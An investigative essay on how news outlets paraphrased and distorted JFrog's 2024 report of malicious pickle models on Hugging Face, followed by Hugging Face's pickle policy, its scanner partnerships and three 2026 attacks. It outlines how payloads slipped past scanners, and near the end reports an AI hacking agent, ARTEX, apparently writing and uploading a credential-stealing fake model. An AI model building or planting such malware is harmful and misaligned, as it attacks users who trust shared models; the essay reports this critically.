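News sites covered JFrog's report within days, mostly by paraphrasing it. The articles in BleepingComputer, Dark Reading, Security Boulevard and DeepLearning.AI's newsletter don't quote Hugging Face or any independent expert on the findings. JFrog's post is their only visible source, so it is easy to see where they differ from it.

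### From "around 100" to "over 100"

JFrog counted "around 100" malicious models. In *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines*, Toulas wrote "at least 100" in his opening sentence and "roughly a hundred" two paragraphs later. BleepingComputer published his article on 28 February 2024, according to Vumetric's 2024 listing of it. On 4 March The Hacker News, another security site, ran the headline *Over 100 Malicious AI/ML Models Found on Hugging Face Platform* above a story that began "As many as 100". The headline and the opening contradict each other, and both are more definite than JFrog's estimate, which could have been slightly too high or too low.

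Security Boulevard and Montalbano, writing for Dark Reading, both repeated JFrog's figure of "about 100". Montalbano's article was titled *Hugging Face AI Platform Riddled With 100 Malicious Code-Execution Models*, although "riddled" is a strong word for roughly one model in 5,000. The models are "malicious" in the title, but she later called them "potentially malicious". JFrog had used both descriptions in neighbouring sentences.

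### How JFrog's doubts disappeared

A difference of a few models matters less than how the articles changed JFrog's statement that most "malicious" payloads were the work of researchers and bug-bounty hunters. Toulas wrote that "some" of the uploads "could be" security research. DeepLearning.AI wrote in *Some Models Pose Security Risk* that other security researchers "may have" uploaded the models. Montalbano and Security Boulevard mentioned researchers' harmless payloads only as a contrast to the baller423 model. JFrog may have meant a larger group than its 100 models when it wrote "most", but none of the four articles reported that claim.

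JFrog's 2024 post did not establish anyone's intentions, and suggested that the people behind the baller423 and star23 accounts might be researchers. JFrog later dropped this caveat too. In a March 2025 press release, it quoted Asaf Karas, chief technology officer of its security division, as saying the company had found "intentionally malicious models" on the Hub in early 2024.

Some of the alarm in the coverage also came from JFrog. It opened its post by warning that the baller423 payload could lead to "large-scale data breaches or even corporate espionage" at organisations around the world. JFrog was describing what such access might allow, and had no evidence that anybody had used it that way. Toulas reported this possibility as "a significant risk of data breaches and espionage attacks".

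### Errors about the payload and its origin

Toulas wrote that the models gave attackers a "persistent backdoor". In security writing, "persistent" normally means that access survives a restart, but the connection that the baller423 payload opened would not have survived one.

He also wrote that the payload worked by "evading detection". JFrog made no such claim about the baller423 model. The only model it described as getting past the Hub's scan was its own demonstration, and NSFOCUS later found that the scan could flag star23's models. Toulas listed the Hub's scans without mentioning that users could still download a file that had failed one, so his readers could easily have concluded that the scanners had missed all 100 models. Montalbano explained that the Hub marked such files as unsafe but did not block them.

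DeepLearning.AI made the most misleading error about who made the models. It said that goober2 "and many other flagged models" appeared to come from KREONET, the South Korean research network, and took this as a sign that researchers had made them. JFrog had linked only goober2 to KREONET, and the second address it published led to a commercial data centre. The error was misleading because many models pointing to one research network would have been fairly good evidence of a research project.

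Security Boulevard and DeepLearning.AI reported JFrog's findings alongside a separate discovery by HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection for AI models. Hugging Face offered a service that converted PyTorch models to safetensors, its safer format, and proposed the new file to the model's owner. The service had to load a pickle to convert it, and HiddenLayer's Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz built a malicious PyTorch model that took over the service during conversion. An attacker could then have impersonated the conversion bot and proposed changes to any repository on the Hub. According to Security Boulevard, the researchers tested the attack on their own copy of the service and alerted Hugging Face before publishing.

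DeepLearning.AI described this as a way to "compromise Safetensors", although the weakness was in the conversion service and safetensors files still could not run code. A reader who missed that distinction might have avoided the format that best protected against the attacks JFrog had found.

Montalbano's closing advice was also unlikely to help. She recommended that developers protect themselves with tools such as Huntr, a site that pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI software but does not check a model before somebody loads it. JFrog had praised Huntr for improving security in general.

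### The story in 2026

Journalists were still citing the finding two years later. In May 2026, The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* put JFrog's count at "more than 100" and in the next sentence referred to "the attack technique, known as 'nullifAI'". That name refers to the technique in two models that ReversingLabs reported in February 2025, as CNCF's *nullifAI*, an incident summary from a software industry foundation, shows. The Next Web also wrongly dated ReversingLabs' discovery to 2024. Its readers would think JFrog had found over 100 examples of a technique that ReversingLabs reported in two models a year later.

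The article argued that the problem had "scaled" since 2024, citing the security company Protect AI, which had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. JFrog had tried to count models with harmful payloads, whereas a suspicious issue may be an ordinary function on a scanner's list, so comparing the two numbers can't show growth. Protect AI also reported examining more than four million models, which is more than the Hub held at the time, so that total may include several versions of the same model.

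### Labels instead of blocks

When JFrog published its report, Hugging Face marked suspicious pickle files as unsafe and left users free to download them.

Labelling models without blocking them was practical because the scanner was so often wrong. At the false-alarm rate that JFrog found in 2025, blocking every labelled model would have removed at least 24 harmless models for each malicious one. Some of those harmless models had many users.

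But a label on a model's web page helps only people who see it. Servers that download models automatically, like those described in the complaint about star23/baller8, never load that page.

Hugging Face blocked some models. It disabled baller8 after several users reported it, the first by 15 December 2023. But star23/baller13, a model from the same account that contained a reverse shell, was still online when JFrog published its post in late February 2024. Hugging Face seems to have dealt with the reported model without checking the uploader's other models, which would have been quick. Nobody has said publicly whether Hugging Face or the uploader removed goober2.

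Hugging Face does not appear to have responded directly to JFrog's report, but one of its employees, mcpotato, reported another model from the star23 account on 29 February, the day after the BleepingComputer article. The timing suggests that someone at the company was reviewing the account by then.

JFrog's post does not mention telling Hugging Face before publication, so it is unclear how much warning the company had. The two companies were already in contact by then, according to Karas, who said in 2025 that JFrog had been "working with Hugging Face since 2023" to help bring models safely into use. The 2024 post did not mention that relationship, which readers might have wanted to know about when judging JFrog's assessment of the Hub's security.

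### The decision to keep pickle

Hugging Face explained its policy on pickle in early April 2024, about five weeks after JFrog's report, in response to research by Wiz, a cloud security company. The Hacker News covered the research on 5 April. JFrog had studied the danger to people who download models, while Wiz studied the danger to Hugging Face itself, which runs customers' models on its own servers. The Wiz researchers Shir Tamari and Sagi Tzadik used a pickle to run their own code on those servers, and warned that an attacker might reach other customers' private models this way.

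Hugging Face responded with a post titled *Hugging Face partners with Wiz Research to Improve AI Security*. The company said it had fixed the problems Wiz found, and discussed pickle under the heading "The Insecure Elephant in the Room". The post refers to "other recent publications by security researchers about Hugging Face" without naming JFrog.

Hugging Face saw three options: ban pickle files, do nothing, or allow them while reducing the risk. It chose to keep allowing them "for now". It argued that many people used pickle for tests and other low-risk work, and found it familiar and easy. It wanted to let them choose their own tools and worried about how a ban would affect them. To reduce the risk, it took on the work of scanning files, labelling dangerous ones, promoting safetensors, and isolating the parts of its own system that ran models.

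Hugging Face also complained that it had been left to solve the problem largely alone, while the developers of the underlying open-source software and the large technology and security firms had been "largely silent". The complaint was partly fair, because PyTorch's developers controlled the loading command that ran the code and did not make the safe setting the default until January 2025. But only Hugging Face could control which files the Hub accepted.

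Hugging Face's post contains much of the case for banning pickle files. The company told users not to use them in production systems and acknowledged that some people "may not understand the risks". Those people are the least able to judge a warning label. A safe replacement already existed. A ban would also depend much less on scanners, because recognising a pickle file is easier than deciding whether its code is harmful.

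The strongest argument against banning pickles completely is that many people relied on existing files. Even in March 2025, popular repositories that offered only pickles received more than 400 million downloads a month. Users would have lost access to those models unless somebody converted them. Converting them automatically would have meant loading huge numbers of untrusted pickles, which HiddenLayer had just shown could be dangerous. Some uploaders would probably have moved their pickles to sites that didn't scan files.

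Hugging Face did not discuss banning only new pickle files. Such a ban would have left old models unaffected while closing the easiest route for new attacks. It has also become less disruptive over time, since only 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 used pickle. Publishers such as OpenAI would have had to change format, but they could manage that. On this evidence, a ban on new files looks better than either a complete ban or the policy Hugging Face chose, at least since safetensors became the usual format.

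The post warned that pickle "may be unsupported in the near future". In November 2026 the Hub was still accepting new pickle files.

### More scanners

Hugging Face continued to allow pickle files and brought in outside companies to scan for malicious code, starting with Protect AI. By December 2024, Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, was checking the files in public repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. Guardian looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats, and draws on reports from bug hunters on Huntr. Hugging Face also redesigned the Hub's pages so they could show results from several scanners side by side.

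The new arrangement did not catch the two models that ReversingLabs reported in February 2025. According to CNCF, Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of being notified, and PickleScan was updated to recognise threats in damaged pickle files like theirs.

On 4 March 2025, JFrog announced that its scanner would cover every model on the Hub and that users would see the results in the existing "File Security Scans" display. JFrog also promised a "JFrog Certified" checkmark for models that users could consider safer. Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, said in the press release that AI had long been a field for researchers and that its security practices had been "quite basic". He did not comment on the models JFrog had found in 2024.

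Hugging Face adopted JFrog's view of the false alarms. It tells users on its page about the JFrog scanner that code inside a model's weights "is not always malicious", and that the scanner therefore analyses what the code does. This analysis addressed the main weakness of the labels. The partnership was also good advertising for JFrog, whose 2024 report had promoted its own security products, because it put the company's name on the Hub's model pages.

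VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, joined the Hub's scanners on 23 October (VirusTotal, 2025). A file's page on the Hub now shows VirusTotal's verdict and links to its full report. VirusTotal was also adding PickleScan to its own tools, so two of the results on a page could eventually come from the same program. Agreement among the five scanners is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent checks.

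All three partnerships gave users more information before they downloaded a file, but none of the announcements said that the Hub would block files that failed a scan or hold back new files until scanning finished.

### Three attacks in 2026

A fake model uploaded on 27 March 2026 exposed both gaps. Its settings file described it as a version of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Three days later, someone found a reverse shell in it. By then users had downloaded it 108 times, and every scanner on the Hub either reported "No issue" or had not yet checked it, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. The uploader had used a method of evading scanners that researchers had already published. Hugging Face removed the model after the finder reported it.

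The "No issue" results are the more serious failure, because they could have reassured a careful user. Holding the file back until every scan had finished would not have helped if the remaining scanners had also missed the payload. A much simpler check of the file's size might have caught it. The finder estimated that a real model with those settings would need about 300 megabytes of weights, and this file was 10 kilobytes. This attacker hadn't included real weights, but another could do so to defeat a size check.

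The repository had 108 downloads but may have had fewer victims. The uploader changed it 12 times in two days, apparently while testing the payload, and some of the downloads may have come from those tests. PyTorch's restricted loader, which had been the default for over a year by then, should also have blocked the code from running.

Many more people downloaded a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that May. The Hacker News reported that the copy installed a program that stole information from Windows computers, and that it reached first place on the Hub's list of trending models, with 244,000 downloads.

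Hugging Face acted faster in November. JFrog described the case in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup summarised. On 24 November, a new account published a fake Llama model that would steal passwords and access keys from any machine that loaded it and send them to a repository on the Hub. JFrog concluded that ARTEX, an AI agent built for hacking, had written and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own access key and database password. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

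Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake model, and the Hub showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the uploader's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that data had been stolen from a real victim. Two of the 13 repositories were fake models, and nine held broken test files. The names of the other two, "loot" and "lootrepo", suggest they were for storing stolen data.

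Same-day removal in November was a clear improvement on the three days it took in March, but the difference came from how soon somebody noticed the models. In both cases Hugging Face acted on models that outsiders had found. JFrog was unusually well placed to notice the November models because it was already scanning the Hub.

The November attack also shows that banning pickle would not be enough. The first fake model carried its payload in two pickle files and in ordinary Python files that would run if the user allowed the repository's own code. The second had no weights, so a rule on weight formats would not have kept it off the Hub.
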